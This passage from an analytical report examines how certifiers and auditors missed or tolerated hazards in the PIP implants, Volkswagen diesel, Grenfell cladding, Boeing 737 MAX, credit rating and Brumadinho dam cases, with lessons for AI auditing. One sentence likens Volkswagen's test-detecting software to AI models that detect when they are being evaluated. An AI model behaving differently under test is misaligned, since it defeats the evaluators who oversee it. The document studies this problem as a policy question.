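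RINA (2018) maintained that its two-stage audit had been satisfactory, and that the factory met the standard when auditors assessed it two months before the fire but no longer did when the fire broke out. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory* describes the audit report as deficient and incorrect. In a later letter, the group argued that RINA should have detected serious safety violations, including an accumulation of flammable material. The activist outlet Liberation News reported that locked doors and barred windows had trapped the workers.

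Some of these hazards fit RINA's defence better than others. A manager can lock a door or stack fabric the day after the auditors leave, but bars on windows take longer to install, and an auditor ought to see them. The audit findings might settle the matter, but according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Factory certification body fails to assist victims of Karachi factory fire*, the organisation behind SA8000 and its accreditation agency refused to release them. Even if RINA is right, its certificate was out of date within weeks, and buyers had no way of knowing.

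RINA wasn't the only auditor to clear the factory. In a statement collected in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, a buyer said that an independent auditor had checked it four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety problems remained on the list, and that the buyer had then placed its orders "in good faith". An article in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* (2020) argues that the SA8000 certificate left neither the owners nor the factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, with an incentive to improve safety. If so, the workers may have been worse off with the certificate than with no audit. That is hard to prove, but the buyer's statement suggests that it relied heavily on the audits.

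### Would a government review have caught PIP?

After the PIP scandal, some people wanted a public authority to approve high-risk devices before sale, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does. *Time to think again over EU scrutiny measure*, an article in the trade publication Clinica, makes the industry's argument that even government approval could not have stopped PIP, and that calls for it rest on "wrong assumptions". The design in PIP's file was sound, and the fraud took place in production.

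French experience largely supports this. In December 2000 Afssaps suspended PIP's silicone implants because it wanted more data on seepage and on how the body would tolerate the gel. Its experts reviewed the company's test reports, and the agency lifted the suspension in April 2001. Within months it had also inspected the factory and asked for the five implants. These checks covered much of what a government review before sale could include, and PIP passed. They could not have found the fraud if it began in October 2002, but they missed it if it began sooner.

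The American record is more awkward for the industry. In 2000 the FDA began requiring full approval for saline implants, which PIP also made, and in May it inspected the French factory. The next month it sent PIP a warning letter about failures to follow good manufacturing practice. The French authorities did not know about the letter at the time. TÜV Rheinland audited the same factory in January and November of that year and found the quality system in order both times. The FDA didn't discover a gel fraud, and PIP said it lacked US approval because its studies were unfinished. PIP's silicone implants never received US approval either, but that proves little, because the United States restricted every maker's silicone implants until 2006. Still, a government review that includes a factory inspection can at least identify a careless manufacturer.

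The industry is probably right that a better review of the file would not have stopped PIP. But this is a reason for more inspection after approval, and it does little to defend the system Europe had. After 2001, Afssaps did not return to the factory for almost nine years. It left routine checks to TÜV Rheinland, whose audit reports it did not receive.

### Inspecting after approval

Afssaps' *Situation Update of the Controls Regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse Company* (2012) recommended regular surprise inspections, which the EU later introduced. For the riskiest devices, the agency wanted these inspections every year, with samples taken for testing. It also wanted inspectors to routinely compare raw materials with finished products and to check the materials' prices, since a suspiciously cheap material may be a poor one.

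The same document questions whether even a surprise inspection would have exposed such an elaborate fraud. Afssaps had an interest in thinking so because it had not inspected PIP for years. Its own inspectors exposed the fraud in two days on an announced visit, but they had a tip-off. Without one, a surprise visit might well have failed if the inspectors had only read production records. Comparing gel purchases with output would have exposed the fraud without a tip-off, even on an announced visit, unless PIP had also falsified its purchase records.

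From September 2010, Afssaps visited the other companies selling silicone implants in France and took samples for testing. It found faults in documentation, manufacturing and the control of raw materials. Of six manufacturers, two received formal orders to comply, and a third faced restrictions for major changes that it had not reported to its notified body. The agency judged that all of them could stay on the market after corrections. Their implants also had CE marks, so certification had left problems undetected even where nobody was accused of fraud.

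Failed implants are another source of evidence, if someone independent obtains them. PIP asked surgeons to hand over ruptured implants, and in September 2008 one doctor wrote to ask Afssaps whether this was acceptable. Failed devices from honest companies can also go unexamined. The Irish Times' *Medical devices often allowed onto market without human tests* reports that investigators could not examine the device in a fifth to a quarter of the incidents notified to Ireland's regulator, because nobody had recovered it from the patient.

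## Manufacturers that hide defects or manipulate tests

PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland with false production records, but a manufacturer can also mislead a certifier without forging documents. It can withhold information, send a laboratory a specimen that differs from the product it sells, design the product to behave differently during tests, or overstate how good a test result was or how much it covered. A check that exposes one of these methods may miss the others.

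| Concealment | Case | What the certifier or regulator received | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting a known fact | Boeing's flight-control software | An outdated description | Asking someone who knew the current design |
| Submitting an unrepresentative sample | Arconic's riveted cladding panel | A pass by a specially arranged specimen | Testing a panel mounted as on a real building |
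| Making the product behave differently under test | Volkswagen's diesel cars | Real but misleading laboratory readings | Measuring emissions on the road |
| Misreporting results | Arconic's folded cladding panel | A pass for one version, presented as valid for both | Comparing the claim with the laboratory's report |

Companies often combine hiding defects with manipulating tests. Volkswagen used software to cheat emissions tests and also left that software out of its applications for approval. Arconic, which made the cladding panels on Grenfell Tower, kept quiet about a failed test.

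### Diesel cars that passed only in the laboratory

To sell a car in the United States, Volkswagen needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each model year, and a separate approval to sell it in California. It had to submit results from the official emissions test and describe every device that could alter the emission controls. The EPA would not certify a car with a "defeat device", which weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason.

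Volkswagen admitted in a plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that it had cheated on U.S. emissions tests. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market. Their supervisors realised that the engine could not both meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers, so the engineers wrote software to cheat. Some of them objected. At a meeting that November, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

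The official test takes place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. To make results comparable, every car follows the same published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software ran the emission controls properly when it detected this pattern and made them much less effective otherwise. In the larger engines, Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, varied the dose of a urea solution that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Using less of it on the road allowed a smaller tank, more luggage space and fewer services.

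In 2012 parts began to fail in some customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving these cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognised a test. To help it recognise tests, they also had it monitor the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed this version in new cars and, during maintenance, in cars it had already sold. It told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

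The laboratory test could not reveal the cheating, because its readings were accurate. An independent laboratory that honestly repeated the test would also have passed the car, so replacing the tester would not have helped without changing the test. Evaluators of AI models face a similar problem when a model detects that it is being tested.

In a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road. Two of their three cars were Volkswagens with the software, and these emitted up to about 40 times the limit that applied in the official test. In its plea agreement, Volkswagen admitted to levels "sometimes 35 times higher" than US standards.

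The study found a discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen learned of the results around March 2014 and spent more than a year offering regulators false explanations, such as driving patterns, and sham fixes. The regulators asked increasingly detailed questions, ran their own tests and threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told California's regulator that some cars controlled emissions differently on the dynamometer than on the road. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device two weeks later.

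Even a suspicious regulator could be misled if it relied on the company's word. In January 2015 California refused to approve Audi's larger engines until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely confirmed this on 24 March, and California approved the engines the next day.

Volkswagen and its subsidiaries had sold about 585,000 of these cars in the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times (2017), Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties, and the U.S. Department of Justice announced Volkswagen's conviction on three felony charges. One charge was obstruction of justice. Before the company's order to preserve evidence took effect, a company lawyer hinted that employees should delete documents, and about 40 employees deleted thousands.

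### Arconic's two fire tests

Arconic's panels consisted of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily. Builders could rivet the panels flat to a frame or, as at Grenfell Tower, have them folded into "cassettes" that hang on rails. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes how Arconic obtained a British certificate covering both versions.

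In December 2004 a French laboratory tested each version for Arconic. The riveted panel got Class B on the European scale, which runs from A1 (best) to F. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was giving off more than 400 kilowatts of heat.

The successful test was itself suspect. In 2016 Claude Wehrle, who had dealt with the panel's certification, wrote to colleagues that Arconic had got its result by "arranging" the system to pass. The Inquiry could not establish how Arconic had done this, but it noted that the specimen had an air gap of at least 50 millimetres, while later tests used a more realistic 20 millimetres. It concluded that the specimen probably did not represent how builders would use the panel, and that Arconic knew the result was unreliable.

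Arconic dismissed the cassette result as an anomaly. It had tested only one specimen, and its staff expected cassettes to burn less readily than flat panels because they have fewer exposed edges. The argument was not absurd, but a second test would have settled the question, and Arconic did not run one at the time. The Inquiry also pointed out that fabricators must cut grooves in the aluminium to fold it, which exposes more of the core, and that a cassette can trap molten plastic. Arconic told customers that the panel was Class B in either form.

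Arconic then sought a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), under a contract that obliged it to disclose all available test data. Wehrle sent the riveted result as "the fire reaction certificate for our product" and did not mention the cassette test. The Inquiry found that he had deliberately and dishonestly misled the BBA. Wehrle, who lives in France, declined to give oral evidence, so the Inquiry relied on his written statement, his emails and other documents.

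The BBA did not know that one of the test reports existed, but it could have noticed that a report was missing. It had received the French laboratory's report, which limited the Class B rating to the riveted panel. It nevertheless issued a certificate in January 2008 that covered the riveted and folded versions without distinguishing between their fire performance. Its project manager thought that the method of fixing didn't matter because the BBA was assessing the panel as it left the factory. But the European test could only be done on a panel that had been riveted or folded, so there was no test result for the panel as it left the factory.

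The BBA was just as accommodating about other evidence. For the back of the panel, it accepted test data from a different Arconic product, a solid aluminium sheet. It asked an outside fire expert for advice, then withdrew the request after Arconic sent more information. Wehrle reviewed the draft certificate at least three times, and the BBA adopted his wording each time.

Arconic's later test results were worse. Inside Housing reports that the cassette failed badly again in 2011 and was rated Class E after tests in November 2013. In January 2014 Arconic rated both versions Class E and told its sales staff to stop using the B rating. But that April its British saleswoman gave the Grenfell refurbishment team the BBA certificate, which relied on the B rating.

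The Inquiry, as quoted by the NZ Herald, accused the makers of cladding and insulation of "deliberate and sustained strategies to manipulate the testing processes". It found that the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a testing body, "was complicit" in the case of RS5000, an insulation made by Celotex. Requiring a laboratory report does little for a certifier if the laboratory helps the manufacturer. Global Insulation reports that the Inquiry also accused Celotex of making "false and misleading claims" to the contractor that installed the cladding.

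Another manufacturer, Kingspan, has long said that its K15 product made up only 5 per cent of the tower's insulation and that the builders used it without the company's knowledge, according to Fox and O'Reilly in *What has the Grenfell report concluded about Kingspan and the construction industry?* The Inquiry agreed that the tower contained little K15, but it examined Kingspan because it thought the way the company tested and marketed K15 had encouraged unethical practices across the high-rise insulation market. Both the BBA and Local Authority Building Control, another certifier, had issued certificates for K15.

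### What Boeing withheld from the FAA's training group

One FAA group judged whether the 737 MAX was airworthy, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots needed to move to it from the previous 737. Boeing wanted no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete in a few hours on a tablet. "Level D" would have required a flight simulator. According to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*, simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per aircraft.

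The training decision depended partly on MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. In June 2015 Boeing employees told the FAA's training group that MCAS could activate only in a sharp, high-speed turn that passenger flights would not normally make. Boeing later expanded it to work at nearly all speeds, including those around take-off and landing. In a statement of facts attached to its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2021), Boeing admitted that it had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the wider speed range but had not told the training group, which needed the information to set the training.

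The training group provisionally chose Level B in August 2016, still relying on the old description. On 15 November, Boeing's chief technical pilot encountered MCAS at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. A senior engineer then confirmed that MCAS could operate outside high-speed turns.

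A week later the pilot proposed removing MCAS from the group's draft training report, saying it operated outside normal flight. He repeated the request in January 2017. The FAA published the report in July with Level B training and no information about MCAS. Airline pilots' manuals and training materials didn't mention it either. The training group learned of the wider range only after the first crash, in October 2018.

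The FAA had kept the training decision for itself, so this concealment did not depend on delegated certification. But the group still relied on Boeing to report relevant changes, much as a private certifier relies on an applicant.

### The acquittal and the end of the corporate case

Prosecutors charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, with deceiving the FAA. In March 2022 a Texas jury took less than two hours to acquit him on four counts of wire fraud. AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case* reports his defence that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the software changes. Flying reports that one juror called the affair more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", and that Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges.

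Forkner's acquittal is hard to reconcile with Boeing's admission that its employees had intentionally withheld what they knew. Boeing made that admission in a negotiated agreement that also barred it from contradicting the statement of facts. Forkner had not agreed to that statement, and prosecutors had to prove his own intent beyond reasonable doubt. The acquittal makes the Justice Department's account of who deceived whom less certain than if it had held up at trial, but it does not show that the training group had accurate information.

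Under the 2021 agreement, the government deferred prosecuting Boeing for conspiracy to defraud the FAA group, and Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. According to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021), most of this was compensation, with $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of the dead, and the criminal penalty was $243.6 million.

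The case went on for another five years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the Department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but in December the judge rejected the terms. In May 2025 the Department agreed not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant. Volkswagen could only propose candidates for its independent monitor, and prosecutors chose among them.

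The judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he thought the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability" but said he had no authority to reject it. Families of the victims appealed, but the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had respected the families' rights and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May the court declined to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). Boeing has paid large sums, but the case ended without a conviction of the company or any of its employees.

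### What a clean file is worth

Suppose that 100 manufacturers apply for a certificate. Ninety make a sound product, and ten know that theirs has a dangerous defect but leave it out of their files. The certifier reads every page and approves everyone, because all 100 files look equally good. Ten per cent of the certified products are defective, the same share as before certification, and spending twice as long on each file would not reduce it.

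The general rule is a simple piece of probability:

odds of a defect after approval = odds before × (chance that a defective product passes ÷ chance that a sound product passes)

If honest and dishonest firms submit the same file, both chances are equal and the fraction is 1, so the buyer learns nothing about the defect from the certificate.

Now suppose the certifier buys each product from a shop and runs a test that catches seven of the ten defective products and never fails a sound one. The fraction of defective products that pass falls to 0.3. The certifier approves 93 products, and three of them, about 3 per cent, are defective. But if the defective products can detect the test, as Volkswagen's cars could, all ten pass again, and the buyer is no better off despite the certifier's extra work and expense.

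Real files are usually more informative than those in the example. Honest firms make mistakes that a careful reader can catch, and dishonest ones leave gaps, as Arconic did when it sent a report on only one version of its panel. A file also commits the company to statements that prosecutors can use later. If five of the ten dishonest firms don't apply because they fear prosecution, the share of defective products falls to five in 95, even though the certifier has found nothing. The number of firms this would deter in practice is a guess. Volkswagen's conviction presumably deters more than the Boeing case does.

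### How often auditors find fraud

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from known scandals, because hidden frauds go uncounted. Certifiers' successes are hard to count too, because when a certifier spots a rigged test and refuses a certificate, the manufacturer may quietly withdraw, with no public inquiry.

In each of these cases, the discovery came from outside the certification process, often after years of approvals. Volkswagen obtained certificates for cars with the software from model year 2009 onwards, and university researchers produced the evidence that led to the software's exposure. Arconic's certificate had been in force for more than nine years when Grenfell Tower burned, and police then obtained many of the company's internal documents. Its representative at the Inquiry accepted that the failed cassette test would probably have stayed secret without the fire. In Boeing's case,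 the training group found out only after a crash. French inspectors, not TÜV Rheinland, exposed PIP. A check that is repeated in the same way every year can evidently miss a fraud for a long time.

The manufacturers' employees often knew much more than the certifiers did. Volkswagen engineers objected to the software in 2006. In July of that year Colin Southgate, who sold Arconic's panels in Britain, warned senior staff that the company had given customers certificates that did not apply to the products they were buying. An auditor who could speak to such people privately might have learned more from them than from the file. But they may not remain helpful to an auditor. In November Southgate suggested that the BBA certify the panel without tying it to a fixing system, which helped Arconic hide the difference between the two versions.

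A proper estimate would require someone to plant known defects in applications, or re-examine a random sample of certified products, and count the defects the certifier had missed. Re-examination would still miss any deception that also fooled the second examiner.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for frontier AI, defined partly by how much the auditor has to trust the company. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the developer. They could rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. They recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI generally, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

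## Certifiers paid and chosen by the companies they certify

PIP and Arconic misled their certifiers, but a certifier can also know enough to be worried and still approve a product, because it might lose the client if it refuses. A company that chooses and pays its own certifier can get too lenient a verdict by finding one that will lower its standards, or by consulting several honest ones and using only the answer it likes best.

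### What a refusal costs the certifier

Suppose a certifier suspects that a product is dangerous. If it refuses the certificate, the client may leave and take its future fees elsewhere. If it approves the product, it keeps the client, but the defect may come to light and cost the certifier other clients, fines or damages. A certifier that cared only about money would approve the bad product whenever

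chance that the client leaves × value of its future fees > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose a client's future fees are worth €600,000 to the certifier today, and there is an even chance that the client would leave after a refusal. Refusing costs the certifier €300,000 on average. Approving carries a 5 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it €10 million, which averages €500,000, so the certifier refuses. These figures are invented, but fairly ordinary changes to them would reverse the decision.

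| Situation | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of approving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | €300,000 | €500,000 | Refuse |
| Client five times as large | €1,500,000 | €500,000 | Approve |
| Harm appears only after ten years | €300,000 | €232,000 | Approve |
| Many rivals, so 95 per cent of refused clients leave | €570,000 | €500,000 | Approve |
| Only one certifier, so 5 per cent leave | €30,000 | €500,000 | Refuse |

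A large client is more tempting because it pays more in fees, while the other business that the certifier could lose in a scandal stays the same. Delay matters because later losses count for less. At a discount rate of 8 per cent a year, a loss ten years away counts for less than half as much as the same loss today. The manager who signs the certificate may discount the loss even more steeply, because they will probably have changed jobs by then.

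Competition among certifiers matters mainly because a client refused by one can go to another. If only one body can issue the certificate, the manufacturer has to fix the product and reapply. Competition also reduces profits, and a certifier with less future profit to lose has less reason to protect its reputation. But lower profits also make each client less worth keeping, so they could make certifiers either stricter or more lenient.

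The inequality leaves out conscience and professional pride, which presumably prevent many bad certificates. But it can have an effect even if nobody does the calculation, because if strict auditors lose clients and lenient ones keep them, the lenient firms grow. Certifiers also more often have doubts about a product than know it to be bad. They can pursue a doubt with another test or accept the client's explanation, as the BBA did when it dropped its request for outside advice on Arconic's panel.

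### When only good news earns a fee

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) develops a fuller version of this model for credit rating agencies. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency gets an imperfect signal of which it is. The issuer, the firm selling the investment, sees the agency's report before deciding whether to pay for its publication. Issuers don't pay to publish bad reports, so the agency earns its fee only from good ones. If it issues a good report despite a bad signal and the investment later defaults, investors discover the lie and disregard the agency from then on. The agency therefore inflates the rating when the fee exceeds the expected loss of future profits.

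In this model, some investors understand the agency's conflict of interest, but "trusting" investors take every rating at face value and buy more of an investment when its rating is good. The issuer gains from selling to them, and the agency takes part of that gain as its fee. Ratings inflation should therefore be worst in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments default, so an inflated rating is less likely to be exposed. It should also be worse for large or repeat clients, which were common in the market for mortgage-related securities. In a sample that the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined, twelve firms had arranged 80 per cent of the subprime mortgage-bond deals.

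Bolton and his co-authors also conclude that investors as a whole are often worse off with two agencies than with one. Most of the damage from competition comes from the issuer's freedom to buy the favourable report and drop the other. In their two-period extension of the model, a single agency and two rivals lie under the same condition. Two honest agencies also do better than one dishonest one.

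Their result probably understates how much competition matters for products that legally need a certificate. In the model, even a sole agency loses its fee if it reports bad news, because the issuer can sell the investment unrated. The maker of a hip implant cannot sell it uncertified, so a sole certifier could refuse the first design and still expect the maker to return with a better one.

### Shopping among honest certifiers

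Shopping can mislead users even if every certifier is honest. Suppose several agencies rate the same bond, each making random errors that average out to zero. A company that commissions one rating and always publishes it gets the right rating on average. If it commissions two and publishes only the higher, the published rating will be too high on average.

If errors are normally distributed, taking the better of two ratings introduces an average bias equal to the typical error divided by the square root of pi, or 0.56 notches. Each additional agency the company asks increases the bias, but by less each time. Asking more certifiers also helps a company get a pass-or-fail certificate. If each certifier has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly passing a dangerous product, a company that asks five of them has a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one pass.

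| Honest opinions collected | Average upward bias of the best rating | Chance of at least one mistaken pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 notches | 10% |
| 2 | 0.56 notches | 19% |
| 3 | 0.85 notches | 27% |
| 5 | 1.16 notches | 41% |

These numbers assume that the certifiers err independently. Certifiers that use the same standard and read the same file tend to make the same mistakes, so a company gains less by shopping among them. The bias also depends on the size of the errors, and doubling the errors doubles the bias. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp made this point about securities in 2009. According to the summary of their model in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), more complex assets lead to more shopping and a systematic bias in the ratings that issuers disclose. Any new technology is likely to have the same problem, since experts disagree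 more about it.

A careful reader could correct for the bias, but only by knowing how many agencies the company had asked. Bolton and colleagues quote the president of Moody's rating business, who acknowledged in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that the market could not tell which agencies had seen a deal but not been hired to rate it. The EU's safeguards against applying to several notified bodies cover only formal applications, so they don't stop a manufacturer from phoning several bodies to ask how each would treat a particular design.

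### What happened when issuers began to pay

Credit ratings are useful for studying the effect of payment because agencies publish many of them and have not always charged the same party. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

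The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved the issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. Because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout, a change in the economy or the companies can't easily explain the result.

But part of the rise may have been deserved. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies consider a company's unpublished information only if the company pays for its rating. An agency that has seen good news in confidence ought to give a better rating. Later research supports this to some extent, since agencies that charged issuers became better at predicting default after the switch, relative to those that charged investors. Charging issuers may have given the agencies better information as well as making them more generous.

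*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) tests the effect of payment without comparing different agencies. It studies loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating, such as the $2.25 billion credit line Walt Disney took out in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would not have changed Disney's interest rate, but one from A to A- would have cost the company up to $225,000 a year. A rating agency with no interest in pleasing Disney would be no more reluctant to make the second downgrade than the first.

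The agencies were more reluctant to downgrade a borrower when a downgrade would cost it more. When that cost rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a downgrade fell by 26 per cent, from roughly 2.6 to 1.9 per cent a quarter. The effect was stronger for clients that were potentially more profitable, and when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate. It persisted when Herpfer and Maturana compared the same loan at different times, so differences between the companies that take out such loans can't explain it. It also doesn't seem to come from borrowers hiding bad news, because the agencies showed the same reluctance after a crash in commodity prices, when everyone could see which borrowers were in trouble.

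Experienced lenders seem to have noticed the risk that ratings were too high. Banks charged higher interest on loans where a downgrade would be expensive, and sold those loans more often and sooner. The investors who later bought them got much less compensation for that risk. This fits the division between sophisticated and trusting investors in *The Credit Ratings Game*.

### The adjustments to mortgage-era ratings

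An analyst at one of the agencies wrote in 2007 that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The remark became famous, but the review that found it covered more than two million emails and turned up only a few that were as embarrassing. S&P's president told Congress that regulators had found no evidence that the company had lowered its standards to please issuers.

The ratings themselves are better evidence. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and divides the income into slices called tranches. The safest tranche is paid first and usually gets the top rating, AAA. The larger an agency lets this tranche be, the more of the deal the issuer can sell as nearly riskless.

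In a 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang compared the share of each CDO that one agency's model recommended rating AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA. They reported that 84 per cent of the agency's adjustments were upward. On average, these adjustments gave AAA status to a further 12.1 per cent of the CDO. The adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the smallest AAA shares according to the model. In the bottom fifth, the agency raised the AAA share from 42.6 to 69.4 per cent. It made almost no adjustment to the top fifth.

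An analyst may have good reason to adjust a model's result if the model omits something relevant, such as the skill of the CDO's manager or the presence of insurance. But neither of these explained the adjustments, and the CDOs with larger adjustments suffered more downgrades by July 2009. Griffin and Tang also found that the agency had usually applied its AA standard for default risk to tranches that it rated AAA. They estimated that the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB, just above junk, if the agency had followed both its model and its published standards. These findings show that the agency's discretion favoured issuers and made the ratings less accurate, but they don't show what the analysts were thinking.

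*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that CDO tranches that both Moody's and S&P rated AAA defaulted more often than those with a single AAA rating. Issuers could have inflated some ratings just by shopping, which means dropping the stricter agency, but if the agencies had kept to their own standards, tranches with two AAA ratings should have been at least as safe as those with one. The paper also found that an agency was more likely to adjust its rating upward when its rival had made more lenient assumptions. The agencies therefore seem to have changed their standards to match each other, which a rule that only required issuers to disclose every rating would not have prevented.

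### Does competition make ratings worse?

Politicians and regulators often wanted more competition among rating agencies, expecting it to improve quality. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, long a small third agency. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate but only from 12 to 15 per cent in transport. This variation allowed Becker and Milbourn to check whether Moody's and S&P changed more in industries where Fitch's share had grown more.

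They found that ratings from the two older agencies rose with Fitch's share. An increase of 14 percentage points, or one standard deviation, was associated with a rating one notch higher for about one company in five. After they controlled for each company's finances and permanent characteristics, the figure fell to one in nine, with weaker statistical support. Ratings also predicted default less well where Fitch's share was higher. Where its share was low, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those S&P rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

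Shopping can't readily explain this change, because Moody's and S&P rated almost all publicly issued US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation would bring, so the agencies put less effort into protecting it. Fitch did not choose its industries at random, and it might have grown fastest where defaults were hard to predict anyway. But Becker and Milbourn found that company accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest.

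Their result is still in dispute. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined it in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, using a different correction for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Research on government bonds suggests that the effect may depend on which competitor gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that ratings from Moody's and S&P were higher after Fitch gained share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance in which the arrival of a second rating agency made ratings more informative. The evidence that client payment affects ratings is stronger than the evidence that every additional competitor makes them worse.

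### Emissions tests at the garage

Ratings are opinions about the future, but certifiers who measure physical products may also give customers the results they want. In many places, drivers must have their car's emissions tested regularly and can choose a private garage to do it. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million such tests from more than 11,000 stations in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Stations with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

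The second finding bears directly on the payment model, in which certifiers are lenient because they lose the clients they refuse. Bennett and colleagues expect the problem to be worst when rules limit price competition, since garages that can't compete on price have more reason to compete on leniency. Nearly everyone at the garage wants the car to pass its emissions test, because the people who breathe the exhaust are elsewhere, whereas a driver who pays for a brake inspection has a reason to want an accurate result.

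A garage can pass more cars than others without cheating, because some neighbourhoods have newer cars. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder therefore looked for manipulation in the test results themselves. They found that the number of results dropped suddenly at the legal limit, where honest measurements should vary smoothly. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Some owners may have repaired their cars in time, but the improvement was so large and immediate that testers were probably adjusting the results.

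### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a waste dam collapsed at Vale's iron-ore mine near Brumadinho in south-eastern Brazil. The waste buried the company's canteen and offices and swept down the valley, killing about 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable in June 2018 and again that September.

The main danger was liquefaction, in which loose, wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows. TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for this. The safety factor is the ratio of the forces holding a dam together to the forces pushing it apart, so a dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. Specialists advising Vale had recommended a minimum of 1.3. In May 2018 one of the engineers wrote to colleagues that the dam seemed unlikely to pass, and that he expected Vale to press them, as usual,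 about whether they would sign.

Another engineering company, Tractebel, declined to sign a declaration for the dam in 2018, and Vale turned to TÜV SÜD for the September one. State prosecutors, who charged employees of both Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide in 2020, alleged that TÜV SÜD had signed to keep Vale's business and win more of it. TÜV SÜD has maintained that its declarations complied with the rules in force. A court would have to decide what the engineers intended, but TÜV SÜD had a clear incentive to sign, because Vale was one of the largest mining companies in the world and Tractebel's refusal had not stopped it from obtaining a declaration.

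TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated the worrying number themselves, whereas TÜV Rheinland would have had to discover a fact that PIP was hiding. Better sampling or a surprise visit would therefore have helped little at Vale's dam. The calculation and the other company's refusal needed to reach someone who had authority over the dam and no stake in Vale's next contract.

### A fake hip implant

In 2012 journalists from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested how easily a manufacturer could find a lenient certifier. They invented a manufacturer and a metal-on-metal hip implant, and approached European notified bodies about certifying it. They modelled the implant on a real one that its maker had recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery. The real implant's metal surfaces could shed particles and ions into the patient's body, and the invented implant's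 file contained evidence of the same danger.

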